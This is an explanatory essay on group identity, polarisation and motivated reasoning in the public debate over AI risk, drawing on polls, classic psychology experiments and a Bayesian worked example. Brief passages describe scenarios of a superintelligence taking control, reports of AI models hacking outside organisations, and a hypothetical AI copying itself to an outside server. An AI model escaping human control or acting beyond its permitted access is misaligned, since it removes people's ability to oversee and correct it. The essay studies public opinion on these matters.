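# Motivated reasoning, group identity and polarisation in the debate over AI risk

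## The disagreement about AI risk and why psychologists study it

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes large-scale harm, up to loss of human control or human extinction. People in governments, universities, AI companies and the general public disagree about how large the danger is and what governments should do about it. Some speak of existential risk, a narrower term that covers only human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Others think such talk distracts from harms that AI already causes. Social psychologists and political scientists study the dispute because they have studied similar ones, such as the dispute over climate change, in which people's groups and parties seemed to affect their factual beliefs. Most of that research comes from the United States, where two parties dominate politics, and its findings may not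 apply to countries with other party systems.

*New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026), an Associated Press overview of the debate, describes two broad groups of catastrophe scenarios. In one, an AI system improves itself until it far exceeds human abilities ("superintelligence") and comes to control people. In the other, a rogue state or a criminal group uses AI to do the damage, perhaps by identifying a lethal pathogen or disrupting food and energy supplies. As early as 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that AI would eventually take control from humans. In May 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety issued a one-sentence statement, which Field (2025) quotes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. The statement called for preventing human extinction by AI to be "a global priority" and named pandemics and nuclear war as dangers of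 comparable scale. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies.

The evidence leaves a lot of room for argument. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, is a synthesis of research that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, with guidance from more than 100 experts. According to Veiga, it describes the likelihood, nature and timing of a loss of control as "unusually ambiguous", and finds early signs of some relevant abilities in current systems, though at levels too low to enable it. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had hacked into outside organisations. Some observers replied that people had disabled some of the models' guardrails beforehand, so both alarmed and sceptical readers could find support in the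 disclosures.

The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". The post passed 150 million views, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry should slow down.

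Others were unmoved. When asked whether he had concerns about extinction, President Donald Trump said "No, I don't have any", and added that he worried about losing the AI race to China (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the fears as a "doom loop" (Claims Journal, 2026, *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning*). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, has little in common with either man on this subject, but he also rejected extinction by 2030 as a fantasy and argued that constant attention to it had made AI's real harms worse (Marcus, 2026, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*).

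### Four kinds of disagreement

These people were arguing about more than one thing. Part of the disagreement is over facts and forecasts about what AI systems can do today and what they will do later. The clearest example is the probability of catastrophe. Field cites two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99 per cent, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. More evidence could in principle narrow that gap, but there is not yet a track record from which to calculate the probability, and Veiga found no widely accepted estimate of when any of the scenarios might happen.

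Two people who accept the same forecast can still disagree about values, because they care about different outcomes or fear different mistakes. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Research can help estimate how likely each error is, but it cannot determine how much medical or scientific progress a person should give up for a lower chance of disaster.

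People also disagree about whom to trust. Vice President JD Vance called the AI companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse", as Sunil (2026) reports in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*. This charge is about the companies' motives, and people can believe it whether or not the companies are right about the danger. Coxon seems to have expected a similar charge, as he told an interviewer that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from inflating the company's value. Outsiders have to rely on judgements about motive more than they would in an older industry because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, developers keep much of the information about their products to themselves.

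Disagreement about policy is the most visible of the four. Amodei wants companies to slow down and spend more time on safeguards. Michael thinks the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with government can deal with the harms.

People who agree on one of these matters may disagree on the others. Coxon and Hubinger gave similar odds of extinction, but one resigned from Anthropic and the other stayed. Trump says he does not fear extinction but has acknowledged a need for some regulation. Vance doubts the companies' motives but still wants Congress and the White House to agree on rules that address the risks and keep the United States ahead of China, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026). This complicates psychological explanations of the dispute. If a survey finds that one party's supporters favour regulation more than the other's, they may think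 AI is more dangerous, but they may equally well think it just as dangerous and trust regulators more. In the second case, a theory of how people distort evidence about danger would be explaining a difference in perceived danger that did not exist.

### Baum's argument: rules and the people who must follow them

Much writing on AI policy is about which rules would make AI safer. In *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017), Seth Baum, a researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, also considered how the people subject to those rules would react to them. He distinguished two ways of getting AI researchers to choose designs that are safe and good for society. Extrinsic measures act on researchers from outside. They may be constraints, which require or forbid certain designs, or incentives, which make some designs more rewarding than others.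 Such measures generally presuppose that researchers would otherwise choose differently, so they need a way to check compliance and punish breaches. Intrinsic measures aim to make researchers want to build beneficial AI.

Baum argues that intrinsic measures are at least as important as extrinsic ones, although earlier research concentrated on the latter. The argument rests on how people react to rules. Laws that require dog owners to clean up after their dogs mostly work despite little enforcement, because owners accept the point of the law. A rule that people resent needs heavier enforcement and may even make matters worse. Baum gives the example of a constitutional ban on burning the American flag, which some people expect would lead to more burning, in protest at the government's suppression of speech. If AI rules work the same way, motives inside the research community can decide whether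 a regulation succeeds. Baum concludes that anyone who wants to promote beneficial AI has to study the social psychology of AI research communities.

The proposed intrinsic measures therefore include building social norms among researchers, choosing messengers whom researchers respect, framing safety in appealing terms and stigmatising harmful designs. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists further ideas from Baum's work. One is to stop describing AI development as a race that somebody wins, because a race run without regard for safety would probably produce a very unsafe system. Another is for researchers to declare publicly that they care about safety, and for colleagues to remind them of it when they fall short. This relies on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's stated beliefs. The review overstates Baum's central claim. It reports Baum as arguing that intrinsic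 measures are "more likely to be effective" than regulation, but the abstract of the 2017 paper says only that they are at least as important.

Baum acknowledged that there was little prior research on promoting beneficial AI and borrowed examples from other areas, including environmental protection. The flag-burning case is a prediction about a law that does not exist. The paper therefore gives a reason to expect that attitudes matter to AI rules, but it doesn't measure how much.

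Later events also complicate Baum's argument. Baum described a field that paid little regard to social impacts. By September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks had written that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. According to Coxon, the companies were racing anyway. Competition may explain this. Bengio and colleagues note that commercial pressure can force a trade-off between releasing products faster and spending on risk reduction. A researcher's wish to build safe AI may therefore change little unless outside rules also bind competitors. This counts against relying on intrinsic measures alone, though Baum never claimed they were sufficient.

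It is also hard to predict who will welcome safety measures, because an organisation can want reliable technology and still object to a supplier restricting how it is used. The review lists the military among the "allies" that want safe AI and could use their funding to encourage it. But in 2026 the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's demand for extra safeguards on military uses of its models, called the terms an infringement of the military's authority and declared the company a threat to the supply chain.

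### Rules that must outlast elections

Baum wrote about researchers, but the reasoning extends to voters, legislators and officials when rules have to last. The forecasts in the September dispute covered about a decade, during which the United States will hold at least two presidential elections and five elections to the House of Representatives. After each one, a new majority can repeal a rule that only one party supports, cut the regulator's budget or appoint people who decline to enforce it. Positions can also change between elections. Veiga notes that the Trump administration was at first reluctant to regulate AI and later became keener to reduce cybersecurity risks.

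The people who must follow the rules will often have had no part in choosing them. Engineers who join a company in 2032 will inherit procedures from 2026, and a treaty could bind countries long after their present leaders have left office. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management by AI companies is still voluntary, and that only a few jurisdictions are starting to turn such practices into law. Voluntary practices depend even more than legal obligations on the people who carry them out.

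Durable governance therefore needs some support on both sides of any political divide. That support is harder to get if backing a rule, or believing in the danger behind it, becomes a mark of belonging to one side. The treatment of Coxon hinted at this. Marcus describes attacks, apparently from the political right, that portrayed Coxon as a Democratic operative without real evidence. Field finds that online debate among experts has begun to turn "tribal", with labels such as "doomer" for people who fear AI and "accelerationist" for people who want it faster. Psychologists have a well-developed theory of the effects such labels can have.

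### Social identity and the minimal-group experiments

Social identity is the part of a person's self-image that comes from belonging to a group. A woman may think of herself as patient or good at chess, which are personal traits, and also as a Catholic, a Democrat or a machine-learning researcher. Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, developed the idea in the 1970s, partly to explain some surprising results.

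Tajfel wanted to know how little it takes for people to favour their own group. He planned to start with groups so trivial that nobody would expect favouritism, then add shared interests, past conflict and the like until favouritism appeared. Tajfel, Billig, Bundy and colleagues published the experiments in 1971 as *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*. In the first, 64 schoolboys aged 14 and 15 guessed how many dots had flashed up on a screen. The experimenters told some boys that they were "overestimators" and others that they were "underestimators", but assigned these labels at random. In the second, 48 boys stated preferences between paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky, and the experimenters labelled each boy as preferring one painter or the other, again at random.

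Each boy then sat alone and divided small sums of money between pairs of other boys, whom he knew only by a code number and a group label. He could not give himself any money. The groups never met and had no history or quarrel with each other. Even so, when choosing between a member of each group, most boys gave more to the member of their own.

On one page, the boys' options ran from 7 points for a member of their own group and 1 for a member of the other, through 13 each, to 19 for their own group and 25 for the other. A boy who only wanted his group to earn as much as possible would choose 19 and 25. Instead, the boys tended towards options that gave their own group less but put it ahead of the other. Fairness also strongly influenced them, and many choices were compromises between equal shares and favouritism.

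The labels may still have carried information, since a boy might suppose that a fellow admirer of Klee resembled him in other ways. Billig and Tajfel tested this in 1973 by telling participants openly that chance had decided the groups. Participants still favoured their own group. Tajfel and John Turner later explained this favouritism with what became known as social identity theory. In their account, people want to think well of themselves, and part of that self-regard depends on their groups, so they look for ways in which their own group compares favourably with another.

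A serious alternative explanation is that each boy favoured his group because he expected its members to favour him, since his own payment depended on the others' choices. In *Raising the minimum in the minimal group paradigm*, Karp, Jin, Yamagishi and colleagues (1993) removed this dependence for some participants by giving them a fixed payment, and their favouritism largely disappeared. Arbitrary labels were therefore enough to produce favouritism in Tajfel's set-up, but the boys may have been motivated as much by an expectation of mutual help as by a wish for self-regard.

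Either account could apply to the camps in the AI debate, whose members share employers, friends and reputations as well as a label. But the boys in Tajfel's experiments were handing out money, not judging evidence. A researcher might steer grants and praise towards fellow "accelerationists" and still read a safety evaluation accurately. Testing whether loyalty to a group also changes what its members believe about the world takes a different kind of experiment.

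## What polarisation means, and how divided the public is over AI

Polls since 2021 can seem to contradict each other on how far Republicans and Democrats in the United States disagree about AI. Some show almost no difference between the two parties' supporters, while others show a gap of more than 20 percentage points. Part of the confusion comes from the word "polarisation", which political scientists use for several different things.

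### What counts as polarisation

Issue polarisation is a wide or growing distance between groups' positions on a question. Pollsters usually track it with the party gap, the percentage-point difference between the shares of two parties' supporters who give the same answer. If 70 per cent of Democrats and 40 per cent of Republicans want a new law, the party gap is 30 points.

The size of a party gap doesn't show whether most Democrats and most Republicans disagree. If 99 per cent of Democrats and 51 per cent of Republicans want a law, the gap is 48 points, yet most people in both parties agree. If the shares are 51 and 49 per cent, the majorities disagree but the gap is only 2 points. Two journalists can therefore report the same poll's numbers correctly while one calls it a bipartisan consensus and the other a deep divide.

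Sorting happens when each party's supporters become more uniform in their opinions. It can happen without the country becoming more divided. Suppose that 50 out of 100 voters want to pause AI development and 50 don't, and that each party has 25 of each. Some years later, 45 of those who want a pause belong to one party and 45 of those who oppose it belong to the other. The gap between the parties in support for a pause has grown from 0 to 80 points, although the country still splits evenly. This can happen without anyone changing their mind about AI, because people can also change party.

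Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust between supporters of opposing parties. Researchers measure it by asking people how warmly they feel towards the other side, or how much they trust it. Two neighbours may want the same AI rules and still dislike each other for how they vote. Perceived polarisation is how far apart people believe the parties are, which they may overestimate. To measure it, a pollster has to ask Democrats what they think Republicans believe, and vice versa, then compare the guesses with the real answers. The AI polls below asked people for their own views, so they are mainly evidence about issue polarisation and sorting.

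### Concern about AI in daily life

The longest record comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation that surveys a randomly recruited panel of American adults. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 46 per cent in 2023 and 51 per cent in June 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,023 adults. Among Republicans the share fell from 59 per cent in 2023 to 50 per cent in 2025. (Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as its supporters.) The gap between the parties shrank from 13 points to one in those two years.

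The national average does not show this. According to the Pew Research Center (2026), 52 per cent of all adults were more concerned than excited in 2023, 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025. The average barely changed because Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions and their shifts roughly cancelled out.

The 2021 figures may not be fully comparable with later ones, because that year Pew began the question by explaining that AI programs learn tasks humans typically do, and it later dropped the explanation. The national share hardly moved when the wording changed (37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022), so the effect was probably small, although it could have differed between the parties.

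In June 2026 Pew asked 3,488 adults the question, and 52 per cent were more concerned than excited. Concern among adults under 30 rose from 47 to 55 per cent in a year, while the figures for older groups changed by no more than 5 points. Pew's analysis, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), divides the answers by age instead of party, so it is uncertain whether the parties were still level on this question in 2026.

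The question is also a loose measure of beliefs about AI risk, because someone who expects to lose a job to a chatbot and someone who expects human extinction would both say they were more concerned than excited.

### Is AI developing too fast?

Questions about the pace of development come closer to what researchers, executives and politicians argued about in September 2026. YouGov (2026), which polls members of an online panel, asked Americans about the pace in May, at the start of June and in late July. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults about it in late September, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives the results.

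| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Democrats saying "too fast" | Republicans saying "too fast" | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 77% | 68% | 9 points |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
| YouGov | 25–27 July | 68% | 56% | 12 points |
| Labow (AP-NORC) | 24–28 September | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

The party gap was more than four times as large in the September poll as in the June poll, but this does not establish a trend because the polls came from different pollsters. YouGov draws its respondents from people who signed up to take surveys, whereas AP-NORC recruits its panel by random selection. YouGov asked whether AI was advancing too quickly, and AP-NORC asked about AI technology in the United States. The organisations may also differ in how they treat independents who lean towards a party. Any of these differences could shift the gap by a few points even if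 public opinion had not changed.

Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, in which 63 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly and 16 per cent chose "not sure". In YouGov's first May poll, "too fast", "about right" and "too slowly" add up to 100 per cent. In the June and July polls, the equivalent answers add up to only 88 and 89 per cent, which suggests that YouGov had started letting people say they didn't know. That change alone could explain the apparent fall in alarm between May and June.

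That leaves June and July as the fairest comparison. The gap grew from 5 to 12 points, mostly because the Republican share fell by 10. However, YouGov's July sample had only 1,559 people, perhaps 500 from each party. If the June sample was about the same size, a rough calculation gives a margin of error of about 11 points for the change in the gap, so a 7-point rise could easily be chance. Republicans may really have grown more relaxed over the summer, and the parties may have moved further apart after Jacob Coxon's resignation and Trump's dismissal of extinction fears in September. These polls are compatible with both changes but do not establish either.

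### What a 22-point gap amounts to

The AP-NORC result is the largest of the four. Democrats split 76 to 24 between "too fast" and all other answers, and Republicans split 54 to 46.

A randomly chosen Democrat and a randomly chosen Republican agree if both say "too fast" or if neither does. The chance of that is 0.76 × 0.54 + 0.24 × 0.46, or about 52 per cent. For two Democrats the chance is 0.76² + 0.24², or about 64 per cent, and for two Republicans it is 0.54² + 0.46², or about 50 per cent.

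A Republican is therefore slightly more likely to agree with a random Democrat than with another random Republican. The 50 per cent rate of agreement among Republicans is the lowest that a two-way question can produce within a group, so they are about as divided on this question as they could be. Democrats are more uniform, but about one in four does not say that AI is moving too fast.

If "too fast" counts as 1 and any other answer as 0, and the parties are the same size, about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers goes with their party. The other 95 per cent is among people who support the same party. On these assumptions, the overall share answering "too fast" is 65 per cent, so the total variance is 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.2275. Each party's share is 11 points from the overall share, so the variance between parties is 0.11², or 0.0121, which is about 5 per cent of the total.

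This calculation groups people who think the pace is about right with those who think it is too slow. Only 8 per cent of all adults think it is too slow, so the grouping makes little difference here. Even a small share of the variance can have large political effects. A little over half of Republican voters support slowing AI down, compared with three quarters of Democratic voters. That difference may be enough for a Republican and a Democrat in Congress to vote differently.

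### Is AI regulation a partisan issue?

In spring 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 citizens and asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Sixty-five per cent said it had done too little. Shawn Patterson Jr., an analyst at the centre, said in *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) that "the demand for regulation is not a partisan issue".

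That is true if a partisan issue is one on which the majorities of the two parties disagree, since 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans chose "too little". It is hard to defend if a partisan issue is one with a large gap between the parties, because the gap was 24 points. The Republican majority was also narrow. With 510 Republicans in the sample, the margin of error on their figure is nearly 6 points, so the true share could have been below half. Another 38 per cent of Republicans thought the amount of regulation was about right, compared with 13 per cent of Democrats.

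Some press coverage missed this distinction. An article on ScienceBlog, *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*, said that Democrats, independents and Republicans wanted more regulation "in roughly equal measure" and that the party gap on AI regulation "shrinks to almost nothing". The correct percentages appear further down the same article. The error probably came from another part of the survey, in which Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done a better job than Trump on eight policy areas. The party gap was smallest on AI regulation, but it was still 65 points, with 73 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans choosing Harris.

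Annenberg asked the same people two questions about AI regulation. With parties of equal size, party accounts for about 6 per cent of the variance in whether people think the government has done too little, and about 44 per cent of the variance in whether they think Harris would have done better. A question that names a Democrat and a Republican measures feelings about the two politicians as well as opinions about AI. A poll about which leader people trust on AI will therefore make the public look much more divided than a poll about what they want done.

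Annenberg is also the best source for a short trend, because it repeated the regulation question between 16 June and 19 July, and 1,241 of the 1,320 respondents had taken part in the spring. Over four months, opinion moved a long way in the same direction in both parties. The share choosing "too little" rose to 80 per cent among Democrats and 58 per cent among Republicans, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The party gap was 22 points, about the same as before. Opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose more, from 57 to 69 per cent among Democrats and from 39 to 54 per cent among Republicans.

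These surveys also help show whether people who want different amounts of regulation disagree about the danger, since they may not. In the spring, 45 per cent of Democrats and 38 per cent of Republicans expected AI's effect on the United States over the next decade to be negative. That 7-point gap is less than a third of the 24-point gap on regulation. People's expectations do affect their views on regulation, as 83 per cent of those who expected a very negative effect said the government had done too little, against 43 per cent of those who expected a very positive one. But even if the whole 7-point difference were between people with very negative and very positive expectations, it would explain only about 3 points of the gap on regulation.

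Something else must explain most of the gap. Republicans may be warier of regulation in general, and Democrats may have thought a question about what "the government has done" was asking them to rate the Trump administration.

### Trust in government and companies

Pew's questions about trust support the idea that people were partly judging whoever was in power. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, with Trump in office, the figures were 61 per cent for Republicans and 74 per cent for Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). New information about AI regulation is unlikely to explain this reversal, since it would have had to reassure Republicans while alarming Democrats.

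Views of companies changed too. In 2024, 60 per cent of Republicans and 59 per cent of Democrats distrusted US companies on developing and using AI responsibly. Two years later the shares were 53 and 65 per cent. The party gap therefore grew from 1 point to 12, and because the same pollster asked the same question both times, this is better evidence of widening disagreement than the YouGov and AP-NORC figures. The change was again invisible in the national total, which stayed at 59 per cent. However, the question measures trust in companies, not fear of AI itself.

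Americans also differ by party on which governments they trust to regulate AI. In a March 2025 survey of 3,605 adults, Anderson and Bishop found that 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate it effectively. Among Democrats, 54 per cent trusted the European Union to do so, as did about a third of Republicans. Few respondents are likely to have compared European and American AI rules in detail. They probably applied their existing opinion of each government to AI.

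### Shared alarm and the race with China

In polls about the dangers of AI, the gap between Republicans and Democrats depends heavily on how serious a risk is being counted. In a survey published in July, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84.2 per cent of Republicans, 85.2 per cent of Democrats and 86.8 per cent of independents saw AI as at least somewhat risky for society. In September, 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans told YouGov that the risks were "very serious", according to *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

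These results need not conflict, because the parties could agree almost completely that there is some risk and still differ on how severe it is. The Wisconsin figure groups a mildly uneasy Republican with a terrified Democrat, whereas YouGov's separates them. But the surveys used different questions and samples, and YouGov ran its survey soon after Coxon's resignation, so some of the 24-point gap could be new.

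Wording matters just as much in questions about extinction. In the YouGov poll that ended on 1 June, 22 per cent of Americans agreed that everyone on Earth would die if anybody built a superintelligence, and half disagreed. A Politico poll in September found that 63 per cent saw a "real possibility" that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Many people evidently think AI could cause extinction but reject the claim that it certainly would.

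Politico's respondents were split on whether it would be acceptable to slow down, and perhaps fall behind other countries, to reduce that danger. Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritise keeping a lead. Respondents shared the alarm but disagreed about what to give up for safety, and perhaps about what China would do with a lead. The public as a whole is split, and the split need not follow party lines exactly.

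The way a pollster describes the trade-off makes a large difference to the answers. In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully, to manage the risks, and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose caution, with majorities across political groups (Balara, 2025). Politico's respondents, who had to consider that slowing down might mean falling behind, were much less united. Politicians could cite the two polls in support of opposite policies.

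In Pew's June 2026 survey, *What Americans think about the global AI race*, 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Views differed more by age than by party, with 56 per cent of those aged 65 and over giving that answer, compared with 26 per cent of those under 30.

AP-NORC found a similar pattern when it asked about government policy. Similar shares of each party wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They differed on competing with other countries and limiting environmental harm. Both of these goals were already part of party politics before most voters had heard of ChatGPT, and the parties may simply have carried their existing disagreements over to AI.

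### Beliefs about who gains and who loses

Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro, Michael Alvarez and two colleagues take a more pessimistic view of the public's agreement in *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, published in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 2026. They asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians whether AI would replace workers or complement them, and how it would affect wages, hiring, prices and product quality. They argue that these beliefs will decide whether politicians can turn AI into a party issue. A voter who thinks AI makes workers more productive has no reason to reward a candidate who promises protection from it.

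*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people by how they answer many questions rather than by age, income or party. It found four types: Complementers, who see AI as a tool that enhances what people can do; Substituters, who expect it to replace people; Skeptics, who doubt it will have the effects its promoters promise; and Uncertains, who have not made up their minds.

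The types predicted what people wanted from government. Those who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt. The beliefs were also associated with party preferences, and the researchers concluded that the public's existing divisions "can be easily channeled toward politics".

The alignment may be less tidy than that implies. Magistro reports that Substituters were more likely to support immigration restrictions, automation taxes and heavy regulation of AI. In the United States, restricting immigration is mainly a Republican cause, while automation taxes and heavy AI regulation are more popular with Democrats. A politician from either party could therefore appeal to voters who fear replacement, and might win some of them from the other party. At least for a while, these voters would then be spread across both parties instead of concentrated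 in one.

The team also ran the survey well before publishing it, in November 2023, when Pew found Republicans more concerned about AI than Democrats. One survey can show that beliefs and party preferences go together, but not which came first. In *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, Dolan (2026) writes that voters tend to adopt the views of their chosen leaders, which a survey of this kind cannot establish. The questions were about jobs and prices, so the four types may not match people's views on loss of control. A Complementer might be enthusiastic about AI at work and still fear a rogue superintelligence. Magistro, Borwein and Alvarez have since obtained a grant to track such beliefs over two years, which could help separate cause from effect.

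### How much voters care

Even a wide party gap has little political effect if voters don't think about the subject when they vote. Political scientists call the importance people attach to an issue its salience. Most Americans have heard about AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, 76 per cent had heard at least a moderate amount about it, and in early October, 83 per cent told Navigator Research, a polling project, that they were hearing news about it.

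Many people, however, haven't yet connected AI with a party. Labow reports that 39 per cent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23 per cent preferred the Democrats and 21 per cent the Republicans. When Navigator asked a similar question for *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), 44 per cent trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, compared with 26 per cent on jobs and the economy and 20 per cent on immigration. In the same poll, 83 per cent didn't know who Dario Amodei was, only weeks after he had called for the industry to slow down. These are indirect measures, but they suggest that AI mattered less to voters' party loyalties in autumn 2026 than older issues did.

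Opinions on such an issue can change quickly, so a single poll can mislead. Navigator found that 55 per cent of Republicans viewed AI favourably in December 2025 and 38 per cent unfavourably. In September 2026 they were almost evenly divided, with 47 per cent favourable and 48 per cent unfavourable, but by early October the figures were back to 54 and 39 per cent. The recovery followed a White House meeting at which Trump told AI companies to regulate themselves, although the timing alone does not show that he caused it.

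### Evidence from Europe

Party gaps are harder to interpret in European countries, where voters choose among several parties and governments are often coalitions. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023, using a Bayesian network, a statistical model of which answers help to predict which others. Whether people wanted legal requirements for AI depended strongly on their political alignment and on whether they thought the EU's planned rules were adequate. Political differences over AI regulation aren't unique to the United States. But the study grouped voters into "left", "right" and "other", which hides any differences between parties on the same side. The survey also took place before the EU had adopted its AI Act, and it can't show whether the divide has since grown or narrowed.

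## Motivated reasoning, and how it differs from honest disagreement

A gap between two groups in a poll shows that they disagree, but not that anyone has reasoned badly. Republicans and Democrats may have seen different evidence about AI, trusted different people or started from different expectations. Psychologists who attribute a disagreement to motivated reasoning make the stronger claim that people believe some things partly because they want to. That claim is hard to test, and some of the best-known evidence for it would look the same if everyone involved only wanted the truth.

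### Kunda's account

Most modern work on the subject starts from a distinction that the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) drew in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer. Kunda called both motivated reasoning, but later writers usually reserve the term for directional goals, where the wish to reach a certain conclusion affects how a person seeks, judges or remembers evidence.

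Accuracy goals tend to make people think harder. In one experiment that Kunda reviews, participants judged a simulated murder trial. Those who expected to justify their verdict to others were less swayed by whichever evidence came first. The expectation helped only if they had it before they read the evidence, which suggests that it changed how they read. But extra effort doesn't always help. In another experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions paid more attention to irrelevant details and predicted less rationally as a result.

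Directional goals work in a less obvious way. Suppose an engineer at an AI company wants to believe that her product is safe. On Kunda's account, she can't just decide to believe it, so she searches her memory for support, and the tests the product passed come to mind more easily than the ones it failed. She objects to flaws in a critical study that she would have forgiven in a favourable one. Each step seems reasonable to her, and she doesn't notice that she would have found different facts if she had wanted a different conclusion.

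The engineer can do this only if she can build a case that she thinks would persuade a neutral observer. If she can't, she accepts the unwelcome conclusion. Kunda wrote that people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". Wishes should therefore have more influence where there is less evidence. People can't deny for long that a model writes working software once they have seen it demonstrated, but they can easily make a respectable case on either side of a forecast about loss of control in ten years.

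In Kunda's own experiments, participants read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Heavy and light consumers did not differ in this way among men, or among women when the article described the health risks as mild. If heavy consumers had doubted the article only because they already thought caffeine harmless, the men should have shown the same pattern. In a later experiment, people threatened by a caffeine study saw fewer strengths in its methods than people it did not threaten. They still recognised which parts of the study were stronger than others, as Kunda's limit would predict.

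Many other studies had no such comparison, as Kunda acknowledged. One early study found that smokers were less persuaded than non-smokers by the US Surgeon General's report on the risks of smoking. The smokers may have wanted to disbelieve the report, but they may also have already thought smoking was fairly safe, and people have an ordinary reason to doubt evidence against what they already believe.

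### Two honest readers

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how much disagreement such ordinary reasons can produce. It describes how a person should revise a belief when new evidence arrives:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20 per cent means odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

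Suppose Maya thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that advanced AI will escape human control, and Tom thinks there is a 1 per cent chance. They then read that an AI system copied itself to an outside server during a test. Both think such an incident is three times as likely if AI will one day escape control as if it won't. Maya's odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75, a probability of about 43 per cent. Tom's rise from 1/99 to 3/99, a probability of about 3 per cent.

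The gap between them has grown from 19 points to 40, even though they read the same report, agreed on how strong the evidence was and changed their views in the same direction, and neither wanted a particular answer. If more independent incidents of the same strength follow, the gap will keep growing for a while and then close.

| Incidents so far | Maya | Tom | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
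| 1 | 43% | 3% | 40 points |
| 3 | 87% | 21% | 66 points |
| 6 | 99% | 88% | 11 points |

A pollster who interviewed Maya and Tom before the first incident and again after the third would report severe polarisation, even though they were on their way to agreeing.

Maya and Tom can also move in opposite directions if they disagree about the source. Suppose the report comes from a campaign group. Maya trusts it and reacts as before. Tom thinks the group searches the whole industry for the most frightening story it can find, and that if AI were going to escape control, the group would have found something worse by now. He therefore thinks so mild a report is half as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, which is a likelihood ratio of 0.5. His probability falls from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, while Maya's rises to 43 per cent.

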